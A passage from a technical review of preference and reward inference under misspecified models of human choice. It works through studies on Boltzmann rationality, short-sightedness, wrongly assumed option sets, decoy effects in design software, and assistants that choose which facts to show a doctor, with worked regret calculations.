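An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. A system given the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as a low discount factor for a person who in fact planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

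The driving task comes closer to measuring regret, but only for a driver whom the system models correctly. A simulated driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars and plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The system's model of the driver uses the correct planning horizon.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
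| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 1.9% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 14.4% |

The most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its reward function, because it merged between the two cars under all four candidate functions. The system's log loss for this driver was therefore close to 1.386, the loss of a system that learns nothing. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake the front car when speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise.

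The last two columns come from a different inference method and a single reward function. The inferred weights were closest to the truth for the driver who planned 3 steps ahead, but regret was lowest for the one who planned 5. Both inference error and regret are probably understated, because the search started from the true weights. Chan and colleagues also report that wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise greatly harmed inference in the driving task, but they measured that harm in log loss.

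### Too much or too little rationality

Some of the harm Chan and colleagues found may come from their choice of β = 10, which makes every departure from the best plan look deliberate. Ghosal and colleagues varied β and measured regret. Their simulated person crosses a 10×10 grid of coloured tiles, and the system has to learn what each of the four colours is worth. The person can demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop a robot partway. Ghosal and colleagues rescale regret so that 0 means the system does as well as one that knows the true rewards, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

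They compare three systems. The default system assumes β = 1. The fitted system first observes the person pursuing four known goals and estimates β from 20 pieces of feedback. The oracle has a perfect model of the person. Each system then infers the unknown rewards from five more pieces of feedback.

When the person was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the default system did much worse than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When the person was more rational than the default assumed, regret hardly changed, although the distance between the inferred and true rewards grew. Ghosal and colleagues explain that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour the same. Measuring only inference error would have made setting β too low look like a serious mistake.

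The harm from too high a β appears to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the theorem for its own setting. But as in the holiday example, the system that Ghosal and colleagues tested can't compensate by rescaling, because they consider only reward functions of one fixed overall size. The system also receives only five pieces of feedback, so a few slips can skew the inferred rewards.

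In the 2026 analysis, rewards can be any size up to a limit. The system can always describe someone noisier than it assumes by inferring smaller rewards, but describing someone more careful may require rewards above the limit. So whether it is safer to guess β too high or too low depends partly on which reward functions the system is allowed to infer.

Ghosal and colleagues also gave the simulated people systematic biases. For a person with both short-sightedness and extremal bias, they report these results for demonstrations:

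| System | Regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Default, β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Correct model of the biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting one number removed about four fifths of the avoidable regret, although the standard errors are large and the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable. With a short-sighted person, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought the results closer to the fitted system's, while raising it to 5 made them worse. A low β makes the system less sure of its misreading of such a person without correcting it, so other evidence can have more influence.

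This makes the Boltzmann model look less harmful than the results of Chan and colleagues suggest, but Ghosal and colleagues often found a large gap between the fitted system and the oracle. For optimistic people, fitting β didn't help at all. The best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so the value the system estimated on known goals was wrong for the unknown one. At some strengths of optimism, no combination of β and rewards came close to describing the behaviour.

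A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still fail to identify their rewards. With a discount factor of 0.1, the simulated person cares about little beyond the next step, and a Boltzmann model fits their behaviour almost perfectly. But it fits about equally well under any assumed rewards, so the system can't infer the right ones, and checking predictive accuracy would not have revealed this problem. The oracle, which was given the person's discount factor, did better.

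The value of β matters more when the system also decides what kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which let the person choose among all possible paths, are the most informative kind only when the person is fairly rational. A very noisy person is likely to demonstrate something uninformative, whereas a comparison limits the choice to two paths that the system has picked because the answer would be useful. A system that overestimates how well people demonstrate will therefore keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

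They checked this with seven volunteers, who steered across the grid with the arrow keys at six moves per second on a slippery surface. Each volunteer was told what the colours were worth, so the true rewards were known. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The results come from 35 trials, five per person, so they are weak evidence of how much people differ.

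More recent work varies β instead of using a single value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β differ between comparisons, giving less weight to judgements that bias has probably made unreliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β. If a robot has asked someone to watch a feature during a demonstration, the system assumes a high β for that feature and a low one for the rest. The two values come from tuning on simulated feedback, so they could be wrong for real people.

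### Whether the error grows in proportion

A system's model of a person can be wrong in ways other than its value of β. Hong and colleagues made several kinds of modelling mistake gradually worse to see whether inference error rose gradually too or suddenly jumped. They measured the size of each mistake as the divergence between the person's behaviour and the system's model, which is the quantity in their theorem, but they did not measure regret.

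In their grids, a goal is worth θ = 3 and a nearer waypoint is worth 1. There is lava to avoid, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The system must infer θ, given that θ lies between 1 and 4, and it assumes a noisy but otherwise rational planner. One simulated person underestimates how often moves go wrong, so they are too willing to risk the dangerous route to the goal. Another has too low a discount factor and prefers the waypoint.

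The distances in this example are invented. Suppose the goal has a reward of 3 and is 20 steps away, while the waypoint has a reward of 1 and is 5 steps away. Every move succeeds, and each reward comes once, on arrival. At the correct discount factor of 0.98, the goal is worth 3 × 0.98²⁰ = 2.00 and the waypoint 0.98⁵ = 0.90. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 0.36 and 0.59, and so goes to the waypoint. A system that assumes 0.98 and ignores noise infers that θ, the goal's reward, is below 1.35, because θ × 0.98²⁰ must be less than 0.90.

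If the system settles on 1.3 and plans the same trip, it chooses the waypoint, and the regret is 1.10. As with the holiday flats, the same error can also cause no regret. On a map where the goal is only 10 steps away, the system still chooses correctly.

In all three of Hong and colleagues' grids, inference error rose with divergence. They describe the relationship as sub-linear, meaning that the error grew less than in proportion to the divergence. They found no case in which a small divergence caused a disastrous error. Small divergences can still matter, because a sub-linear curve that starts at zero is steepest near zero, where each unit of divergence adds the most error. The results are shown in plots, with no figures for the slope.

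Lunar Lander gave similar results. The player must land a spacecraft on a pad, and the system must infer where the pad is. A simulated pilot who misjudges how much power it takes to move sideways lands short of the pad. A system that assumes competent flying then infers that the pad is closer to the landing spot than it is. Hong and colleagues also simulated beginners by stopping a pilot's training early. For both kinds of pilot, inference error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

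These beginners don't improve while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who do, and notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assumed fixed behaviour. To a system that ignores learning, a person's early mistakes with an unfamiliar tool and their later skill would look like evidence of two different goals.

To test real human errors, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then had the inference system assume a mixture of near-perfect flying and the imitated human flying. Inference error fell as the human share rose.

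That result is encouraging but somewhat artificial, because the researchers improved the model by blending in the correct answer, which a developer doesn't have. A developer who corrects one bias and overlooks another may not get steadily closer to the truth. The program also imitates ten people at once, so the test can't show what happens when a system has to model only one of them.

### Options the person did not have

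A system can have the right β and discount factor and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman and colleagues isolated this error on grids with lava and a goal worth 2. The simulated person picks the best path from one list, and the system interprets the choice as if it came from a different list. They measured regret relative to the correct model, so it can be negative.

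| Did the person have the best path? | Paths the system assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues leave out cases in which the person picks a path that the system had treated as impossible. In those cases, the system would detect the mistake at once and could fall back on a safe default.

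The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. This holds when the best path is on both lists, since the person then picks it either way. If each pair of lists is also as likely as its reverse, the average regret is exactly zero. In practice, the errors may all run in one direction and not cancel out, because a developer can easily forget that people overlook things.

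Each row summarises 24 runs, and the median regret was zero in every row. The mean in the last row can mislead, because the worst run had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of that mean. So this kind of error usually causes no regret, but it can occasionally cause regret of more than twelve times the value of the goal.

The largest losses arise when the system learns the opposite of the person's true preferences. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the person has only two paths, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The system's list of available paths wrongly includes several shorter ones with less lava and omits the worse path that the person rejected. The chosen path is the longest on that list and has the most lava, so the system infers that the person prefers more lava and longer paths.

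An invented commute shows why the missing bad option matters. A bridge is closed, so a driver has to choose between routes of 60 and 70 minutes and takes the shorter one. The system's model leaves out the closure and lists routes of 30, 45 and 60 minutes. Suppose the model assumes β = 1 and that each ten minutes of driving is worth either −1 or +1 to the driver. The driver's choice is then 20 times as likely if they enjoy driving as if they dislike it. Adding the 70-minute route to the list lowers the ratio to 6.5. The result still wrongly favors enjoyment, but less strongly, because the model now includes a longer trip that the driver avoided.

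The lists in these experiments were random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested a plausible human bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal because people take the word "goal" to mean the place to finish. The system treats the goal as one feature among several and also considers a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. This small mismatch caused a regret of 0.666, about three times the mean for that kind of error with random lists.

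Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, since this makes it less likely that the person's choice is the worst on the list. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give a reason to assume a shorter one. They prove that a system becomes overconfident if it overestimates what the person could have done, and cautious if it underestimates this. If a robot sees someone spill a little coffee and assumes they could have carried the cup perfectly, it infers that they meant to spill. If it assumes they couldn't have done better, it considers it just as possible that they wanted to spill nothing.

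The two studies also differ on confidence. When the best path was on both lists, Freedman and colleagues found that systems with too short a list tended to be overconfident and systems with too long a list underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey's argument implies that if people always choose perfectly, each extra rejected option can only rule out more goals. If choices are noisy, an extra option can cancel evidence. For example, someone picks tea over coffee, and the system is deciding between two explanations. Either they like tea and juice equally and coffee less, or they like tea and coffee equally and juice less. The choice favours the first explanation. But if the system believes that juice was also on offer, tea is an equally likely choice under both explanations, so the choice doesn't help the system decide between them.

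The cautious approach works better in the commuter example. A system that listed only routes confirmed to be open might have listed only the 60-minute route. It would have learned nothing from the trip, but it would not have inferred that the driver likes traffic.

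## Simulated design tasks in engineering and chemistry

In the grid and driving studies, the system inferred a person's goals from their actions. Design software can instead ask an engineer which of three possible car structures they prefer, then use the answer to choose the next three. De Peuter and colleagues simulated this process for car structures, drainage networks and chemical synthesis, using a choice model that allows for context effects. However, these were matched simulations, in which the designers chose exactly as the system assumed, so they can't measure the utility lost by using a wrong model.

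### A choice model with noisy perception

The choice model comes from a theory that the psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016. In this theory, people choose as well as they can but perceive the options imprecisely. A choice takes four steps.

1. The person makes a rough estimate of each option's utility. The estimate equals the true utility plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.
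2. The person compares every pair of options on every attribute and judges one to be lower, higher or about the same. Differences within a tolerance τ count as "about the same". With probability ε, a random answer replaces the correct one.
3. The person combines the estimates and comparisons with a general idea of what such options are like, and works out the expected utility of each option.
4. The person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

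For example, someone whose tolerance for hotel prices is £10 judges rooms at £95 and £100 to cost about the same. If ε is 0.15, 15% of comparisons are answered at random. A third of those answers are right by chance, so a tenth of all comparisons are wrong.

The comparisons matter in step 3 because being better than something else is evidence of being good. This is enough to produce a decoy effect. In the holiday example, flat A scores (8, 4) for location and comfort, flat B scores (4, 8), and the decoy D scores (3, 7). Suppose the person knows only that scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 10, makes every comparison correctly, and has no direct estimate of utility. When only A and B are available, each has the higher score on one attribute. The higher of two random scores averages 6.67 and the lower 3.33, so both flats have an expected utility of 5.

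When D joins them, the person ranks three flats on each attribute. Three random scores average 7.5, 5 and 2.5 from highest to lowest.

| Flat | Location | Comfort | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best: 7.5 | Worst: 2.5 | 5 |
| B | Second: 5 | Best: 7.5 | 6.25 |
| D | Worst: 2.5 | Second: 5 | 3.75 |

The person now picks B, although A is just as good. Direct estimates of utility weaken the effect. Someone who could judge each flat's utility exactly would not need the comparisons and would remain indifferent between A and B.

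In this model, the person's preferences stay fixed and only their evidence about the options changes. A system therefore has a fixed utility to infer, and regret has a definite value. Some researchers have instead taken context effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences.

### Replacing the integrals with neural networks

To infer the weights w that a person gives to the attributes, a system needs the probability of each choice under each possible w. Write θ for the perception parameters (σ, ε and the tolerances), ũ for the person's utility estimates and õ for their comparisons. The probability that the person picks option y from the set x is

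P(y | x, w, θ) = ∫∫ P(y | ũ, õ, w, θ) · P(õ | x, θ) · P(ũ | x, w, θ) dũ dõ

The system has to average over ũ and õ because it can't observe what the person perceived. Three options with six attributes give 18 comparisons, each with three possible results, so there are 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) possible patterns. Each pattern can occur with any combination of utility estimates.

Working out what the person would pick after one set of perceptions requires another integral. The person doesn't know the options exactly either, so their expected utilities are averages over every set of options that could have led to the same perceptions. Random sampling can approximate both integrals, but accurate estimates require many samples. The system would also have to repeat the calculation for every set of weights it considers and every question it might ask.

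De Peuter and colleagues instead train one neural network for each integral. They can produce unlimited training data by simulating choices:

1. Draw weights, perception parameters and a set of options at random.
2. Calculate the true utilities, then generate the noisy estimates and comparisons.
3. Train a network called û to predict the true utilities from the noisy perceptions, with squared error as the penalty.
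4. Once û works, let each simulated person pick the option that û rates highest.
5. Train a network called q̂ to predict these picks from the options, weights and perception parameters, with log loss as the penalty.

The penalties make the integrals unnecessary. The mean has the lowest average squared error of any prediction, so û learns the expected utility. Log loss is lowest on average when the forecast matches the true frequency, so if 30% of simulated people with the same weights and parameters pick the second of three designs, q̂ minimizes its loss by predicting 30%. The trained q̂ is called the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate, or CRCS. For the car task, training on a laptop took about one hour for û and two for q̂.

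The networks approximate the cognitive model well but imperfectly. In a test on sets of three gambles, û ranked the options in the same order as the older sampling method in 92.3% of cases. The second network reproduced the range of decoy effects that the original model predicts but was less sensitive to the noise level σ.

CRCS also works only for a fixed number of options, and û must be trained on a wide range of option sets. Design tasks suit CRCS well because the software can generate as many designs as training requires.

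### Asking the most informative question

In the car and drainage tasks, the system begins with every set of weights equally likely and a broad range of perception parameters. It then repeats the same steps:

1. It generates 1,000 candidate questions, each showing three designs drawn at random, and selects the question with the highest expected information gain.
2. The simulated designer picks one of the three designs.
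3. The system multiplies the probability of each set of weights and parameters by the probability that CRCS gives to this choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It recommends the design with the highest expected utility.

Recommendations come from the Pareto front, the set of designs where improving any objective would worsen another. Regret is relative to the designer's favourite design on this front.

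Expected information gain measures how much the answer should teach the system:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the system knew the weights and parameters

Suppose the system considers two sets of weights equally likely, and a question asks the designer to choose between a light car and a safe car. If both sets predict the same probabilities, whether 50–50 or 90% for the light car, the gain is zero because the answer can't distinguish them. If one set predicts a 90% chance of the light car and the other 10%, the system gives each car a 50% chance overall, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the weights would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

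### The three tasks

De Peuter and colleagues show their main results as charts, so the values in the last row are approximate readings.

| | Car crash structure | Water drainage | Chemical synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer trades off | 3 objectives | 6 objectives | 5 features of a route (the paper lists 6) |
| Simulated designers | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Questions to each | 50 | 100 | 50 |
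| Measure | Regret | Regret | Highest true utility among the top k routes |
| Result | From about 0.05 to about 0.01 | From about 0.025 to about 0.005 after 75 questions | Between about 0.64 and 0.78 for both planners |

The car task concerns the frontal frame, and the designer chooses the thickness of five metal parts. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), which uses the same problem, explains the three objectives. They are the vehicle's mass, its acceleration in a frontal collision as a proxy for injury to the occupants, and the intrusion of the toe board as a proxy for damage to the cabin. De Peuter and colleagues score a design by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal:

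shortfall = max over objectives i of wᵢ × |gᵢ − ideal value of gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the design's result on objective i, and a smaller shortfall is better. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for mass, 0.3 for acceleration and 0.2 for intrusion, and a design misses the three ideals by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The weighted shortfalls are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.08, so acceleration determines the score. Making this car slightly lighter would not help the designer at all. The drainage task uses an ordinary weighted sum, in which every improvement counts.

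Regret fell quickly in both tasks, mostly within the first ten questions. The starting values show the regret of a system that recommends a compromise without asking any questions. From there, regret fell by about four fifths after 50 questions in the car task and by a similar share after 75 questions in the drainage task. If a wrong choice model had led to a regret above 0.05 in the car task, the designer would have been better off with a system that asked no questions.

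The system's estimates of the weights improved less than its recommendations. The distance from the true weights fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2 in the car task, and from about 0.45 to about 0.30 in the drainage task. This distance is averaged over all the weights not yet ruled out, so it includes remaining uncertainty as well as error. If each objective's shortfall ran from 0 to 1, an error of 0.2 in the weights could change a car design's utility by up to 0.2. The 2e argument would then allow a regret of up to 0.4, but the actual regret was about 0.01.

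The number of runs in the car experiment is unclear. The paper reports 300, but its table of computing times lists nine hours per run and 4,500 hours in total, which implies 500.

### The comparison in the chemistry task

Retrosynthesis planning works backwards from a target molecule to chemicals that a laboratory already has or can buy. De Peuter and colleagues modified AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner that searches for routes using a fixed score:

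score = 0.95 × share of molecules in stock + 0.05 × depth of the search tree

The score is the same for every chemist. Their version replaces it with a weighted combination of features such as the cost of the reactants, the stability of the intermediate molecules and the feasibility of the reactions. Another feature is the output of a model trained on 47,055 routes from the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*.

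The chemistry experiment used 100 simulated chemists with different weights. Each chemist's weights were inferred from 50 answers, and routes to 100 molecules were then planned for each chemist. The score for each molecule was the highest utility that the chemist would get from any of the planner's top k routes. The personalised planner did better than AiZynthFinder for every k, with p-values below 10⁻⁵².

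With up to 10,000 pairs of results, even a small advantage can produce a p-value that low. The chart for both planners runs only from about 0.64 to 0.78, so the gain at any k was about 0.15 at most. The personalised planner also found slightly fewer complete routes on average (42.75 compared with 45.62), although the number varied widely for both planners (standard deviation about 29).

This is the only one of the three tasks in which CRCS has a competitor, and that competitor, AiZynthFinder, doesn't infer the chemist's preferences. A chemist who cares mostly about cheap reactants will probably do better with a planner that accounts for this preference than with one that ignores price, whichever choice model was used to infer it. A Bradley-Terry model might have produced equally useful weights.

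To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to run the new planner with three sets of weights: equal, inferred with Bradley-Terry, and inferred with CRCS. Comparing the CRCS results with the equal-weight results would show the value of asking the chemist questions, and comparing them with the Bradley-Terry results would show the loss from misspecification.

### True and assumed choice models

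The car and drainage tasks have no competitor. De Peuter and colleagues generated the simulated designers' choices with q̂ itself, so these designers match the system more closely than people who follow the cognitive model would. If q̂ is a poor copy of the cognitive model in some situation, the simulated designers have the same flaw, so the flaw can't lead to wrong predictions of their choices.

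The paper also gives only one distribution for the weights, which means the system's starting beliefs match the population of designers. In these conditions, nobody could make better use of the answers on average:

1. Average regret is the average utility of the designers' favourite designs minus the average utility of the recommended designs.
2. The system can't change what the designers' favourites are worth.
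3. If its beliefs are correct given the answers, recommending the design with the highest expected utility makes the average utility of its recommendations as high as possible.

The argument assumes exact calculation and takes the questions as given. Under those assumptions, whichever model the designer follows, CRCS or Bradley-Terry, would outperform the other. Because that result is expected, the size of the difference is what matters, and measuring it requires testing both models on both kinds of designer.

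| How the designer chooses | Regret if the system assumes Bradley-Terry | Regret if the system assumes CRCS |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Not reported | Not reported |
| CRCS | Not reported | About 0.01 for the car and 0.005 for drainage |

The difference between the two cells in the bottom row would be the loss from ignoring context effects. The difference in the top row would be the loss from allowing for context effects that don't exist, which may be small. If a designer's tolerances are very wide, every comparison comes out as "about the same", so they pick the option with the highest noisy estimate, and their choices are close to those of a logit model. CRCS infers the tolerances along with the weights, so it could adapt to a Bradley-Terry designer, but no setting of a Bradley-Terry model produces a decoy effect.

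The missing comparison would have added little running time. When the same researchers ran a similar question-and-answer procedure on recorded human choices, it took about eight seconds per participant with Bradley-Terry and 20 hours with CRCS.

According to the abstract, the simulations significantly improve utility in a range of real-world tasks. The charts support this for synthesis, where the method is compared with a planner that ignores preferences. For the other two tasks, they show only that the method improves on its own starting point. In the body of the paper, the stated aim of the tasks is more modest: to test feasibility. In their talk slides, De Peuter and colleagues say the tasks show that CRCS is practical for real design problems.

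### A small version of the missing experiment

An invented example can fill in all four cells. Half of the designers want the lightest car and half want the safest. Each designer answers 50 questions, each offering a light design, a safe design and a decoy that is slightly worse than the safe design in every respect. Nobody picks the decoy. The system then recommends the light car or the safe one, and a wrong recommendation lowers the designer's utility by 1 unit.

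| How the designer chooses | Wants a light car: picks the light design | Wants a safe car: picks the light design |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 60% | 40% |
| Influenced by decoys | 45% | 25% |

A system that assumes a logit model recommends the light car if the designer picked the light design more than 25 times, and tosses a coin at exactly 25. A system that allows for the decoy predicts that every designer will pick the light design less often, so it recommends the light car after 18 or more such picks. The average regret is calculated from the binomial distribution.

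| How the designer chooses | System assumes logit | System allows for the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Influenced by decoys | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Most of the loss falls on designers who want a light car but are influenced by decoys. The logit system recommends the safe car to them 76% of the time, while designers who want a safe car almost always get it. Asking more questions makes the problem worse, because the share of light picks settles at 45%, from which the system infers a preference for safety. Allowing for a decoy effect that isn't there causes an equal loss in this example, but only because the system assumes a fixed strength for the effect. A system that could estimate the strength would do better.

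The result also depends on where the decoys are. Suppose that 25 of the 50 decoys are worse versions of the light design and raise its share by 15 percentage points instead of lowering it. The two systems then make the same recommendation after every possible set of answers, so assuming the wrong model causes no loss of utility.

In the car and drainage tasks, the candidate questions contained random designs, so decoys could appear next to any kind of design and their effects might partly cancel. But the system selected the most informative questions, and this selection may not have been balanced.

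Decoys may also be rarer in the drainage task than in the car task. If designs varied independently on each objective, a given design would beat another on all three objectives with probability 1/8, so a question with three designs would contain 0.75 such pairs on average. With six objectives, the average would be only 0.09. Real objectives conflict, which makes these pairs rarer still. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency as a problem for design software, because with many objectives almost no design is clearly worse than the others. A Bradley-Terry system might therefore lose more utility in the car task than in the drainage task, although other context effects can occur without one design being worse in every respect.

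### A wrong model also asks the wrong questions

Both systems in the invented example ask the same questions, but in practice each would use its own choice model to select them. A wrong model could therefore cause a system to misread the answers and to keep asking questions that it wrongly rates as informative. For instance, a system whose model ignores decoy effects may treat a question with a decoy as a clean test of whether the person prefers a light car or a safe one.

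*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tests the effect of a wrong preference model using simulated people who make moral choices. The system assumes that each feature of an option adds to its value independently, but the simulated person may care about combinations of features or follow a decision tree. The further the person's preferences were from the assumed form, the worse questions chosen by active learning performed compared with random ones, and in some cases random questions did as well or better.

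*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) sets up a similar mismatch for gambles. The simulated choices follow prospect theory, but the system fits expected utility theory to them, and the settings ensure that the fit is never perfect. The researchers expected that assuming noisier choices would reduce the bias from badly selected questions. This resembles Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess a low β. Both studies measure how well the system predicts choices, not how good its decisions are.

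A full comparison of CRCS and Bradley-Terry would therefore need some runs in which both systems receive the same random questions and others in which each selects its own. The difference in regret under random questions would measure the loss from misreading answers. Any change in that difference when the systems select their own questions would show how much the choice of questions increases or reduces the loss.

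### Later studies of design software

No study published by October 2026 appears to have compared CRCS with Bradley-Terry in this way. The closest, *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens when a system wrongly assumes that all the answers come from one set of priorities. The assumption is wrong if, for example, someone puts cost first in one comparison and safety first in the next, or if several people with different priorities share the answering.

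One of the three tasks is to design a chemical process for making PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. It has 10,000 simulated designs and seven objectives, including return on investment, global warming potential and toxicity to humans. The simulated answers come from three sets of priorities: economic (40%), environmental (35%) and health-related (25%). After each question, the priorities have a 20% chance of being drawn again. The other two tasks are standard mathematical test problems with six and eight objectives.

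| Priorities behind the answers | System assumes one set | System allows for several |
|---|---|---|
| Several sets | Regret 0.697 | Regret 0.282 |
| One set | Lowest regret | Slightly higher regret |

The figures in the top row come from a single unnamed task and compare an earlier method by Ozaki and colleagues with the new one. The reduction is about 60%, but the methods also estimate preferences with different algorithms, so the wrong assumption may not account for all of it. There were also few runs (five according to the main text, three according to the appendix). The results in the bottom row are what we would expect if a simple model is correct, and the more flexible system lost little by allowing for priorities that didn't exist.

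This study measures regret against the design with the highest average utility across all the priorities. This benchmark suits a committee that needs a compromise, but it is less obviously suitable for one person whose priorities changed because a decoy or a passing concern influenced an answer.

Dubey and colleagues also gave the system the wrong formula for utility. In that formula, as in the car task, only one weighted objective determined the score, but the simulated designer used a weighted sum. Regret was almost the same as with the correct formula. Quadt and colleagues also use a simplified form of utility, a decision tree that gives the same value to every design within a region. In their tests on mathematical problems, the tree was better than two existing methods at finding the designer's favourite design, though its final set of designs was slightly worse on average. They applied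 it to car crash safety, with a simulated designer, mainly to show that an engineer can read the tree to see which objectives matter most.

These results are mildly encouraging about errors in the form of the utility function, but they don't apply to errors in the choice model, because Dubey and colleagues use the same choice model to learn preferences and to simulate the designers' answers. In both, the probability of preferring one design to another depends only on the difference in utility plus random noise.

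Both later studies also ask about two designs at a time, so no third design can act as a decoy. This might be a simple way to avoid some context effects without modelling them. Bradley-Terry would still be wrong for a designer who follows the cognitive model, because comparing attributes also affects choices between two options. An attempt to fill in the table should therefore include both two-design and three-design questions.

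A simulated designer who follows CRCS is still simpler than a real one, because each answer depends only on the designs on the screen. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes modelling people who think about the system and choose their answers to change what it does next. An engineer who notices that the software keeps suggesting heavy cars might pick a lighter design than they want so that it suggests lighter ones. Under both Bradley-Terry and CRCS, that answer would be treated as a sincere preference for the lighter car.

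## Simulated assistants that select information or prompt action

The design software asked questions and then recommended a design itself. Many assistants leave the final decision or action to the person. A hospital system may suggest which tests to run while a doctor makes the diagnosis, and a phone app may remind a patient to exercise, but the patient decides whether to do it. These assistants usually have a known goal, such as an accurate diagnosis or a healed shoulder, whereas a system that learns from demonstrations has to infer one. The assistants do have to predict how the person will respond, and if the prediction is wrong, they may suggest the wrong test or send a useless reminder.

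### The value of showing someone a fact

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse an assistant that selects which features a person sees before making a prediction. For example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection from test results. The true risk is a weighted sum of the results:

risk = c + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

The results are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The doctor assumes that any unseen result is average and combines the results they see using their own weights, h₁ to hₙ, which may be wrong. The loss is the average squared error of the doctor's estimate.

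The value of showing one feature follows in three steps.

1. If the person doesn't see the feature, the estimate lacks its contribution a·x, which adds a² to the average squared error.
2. If the person sees it, they count it as h·x, which adds (a − h)².
3. The value of showing the feature is the difference:

V = a² − (a − h)² = 2ah − h²

When a is positive, V is positive only if h lies between 0 and 2a, so someone who gives a feature more than twice its true weight makes better estimates without it. Noti and colleagues give the example of weather apps. Many display humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air feels.

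In their medical example, the doctor has three tests available.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Value of showing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

With no tests, the doctor's average squared error is 0.14. Tests 2 and 3 together reduce it to 0.0925, the lowest possible. An assistant that assumes the doctor reads every test correctly would order all three and raise the error to 0.2525, which is worse than ordering no tests and gives a regret of 0.16. This assistant assumes that h equals a, so its formula becomes V = a², which overvalues every misread feature by (a − h)².

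### Errors about the world and errors about the person

An assistant that models the person can still have the wrong value for a or h. Suppose a feature has a = 1 and h = 0.6, so that V = 0.84, and the assistant is wrong by 0.2 about one of the two weights. Suppose also that the assistant can show only one of two features, and that it values the other feature correctly.

| Assistant's mistake | Estimated value | Error in value | Regret if the alternative is worth 1.0 | Regret if the alternative is worth 0.7 |
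|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a to be 1.2 | 1.08 | +0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Takes a to be 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Takes h to be 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes h to be 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

As with the holiday flats, an error causes regret only if it changes the choice. Noti and colleagues prove that regret can't exceed the assistant's combined errors in valuing the features it wrongly swapped. This is the 2e argument with a separate e for each feature. They conclude that if two features differ greatly in value, the assistant can make large errors and still choose correctly, and if the values are close, choosing the wrong one causes little regret. But the doctor's first test shows that an assistant that is wrong enough about the person can leave them worse off than having no assistant.

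Misjudging the true weight a by ε changes a feature's estimated value by 2ε|h|. Misjudging the person's weight h by ε changes it by 2ε|h − a|, plus or minus ε². The first error grows with h because a feature affects the person's estimate only to the extent that they use it. The second is small when h is close to a because V peaks at h = a and changes slowly nearby.

For a positive a, errors about the world therefore matter more than errors about the person once h is above about a/2. The reverse is true when the person barely uses the feature or reads it in the wrong direction. With a = 1 and h = 0.2, an error of 0.2 in a throws off the feature's estimated value by 0.08, while the same error in h throws it off by 0.28 or 0.36, depending on its direction. A hospital would gain most from studying how doctors read the tests they underuse.

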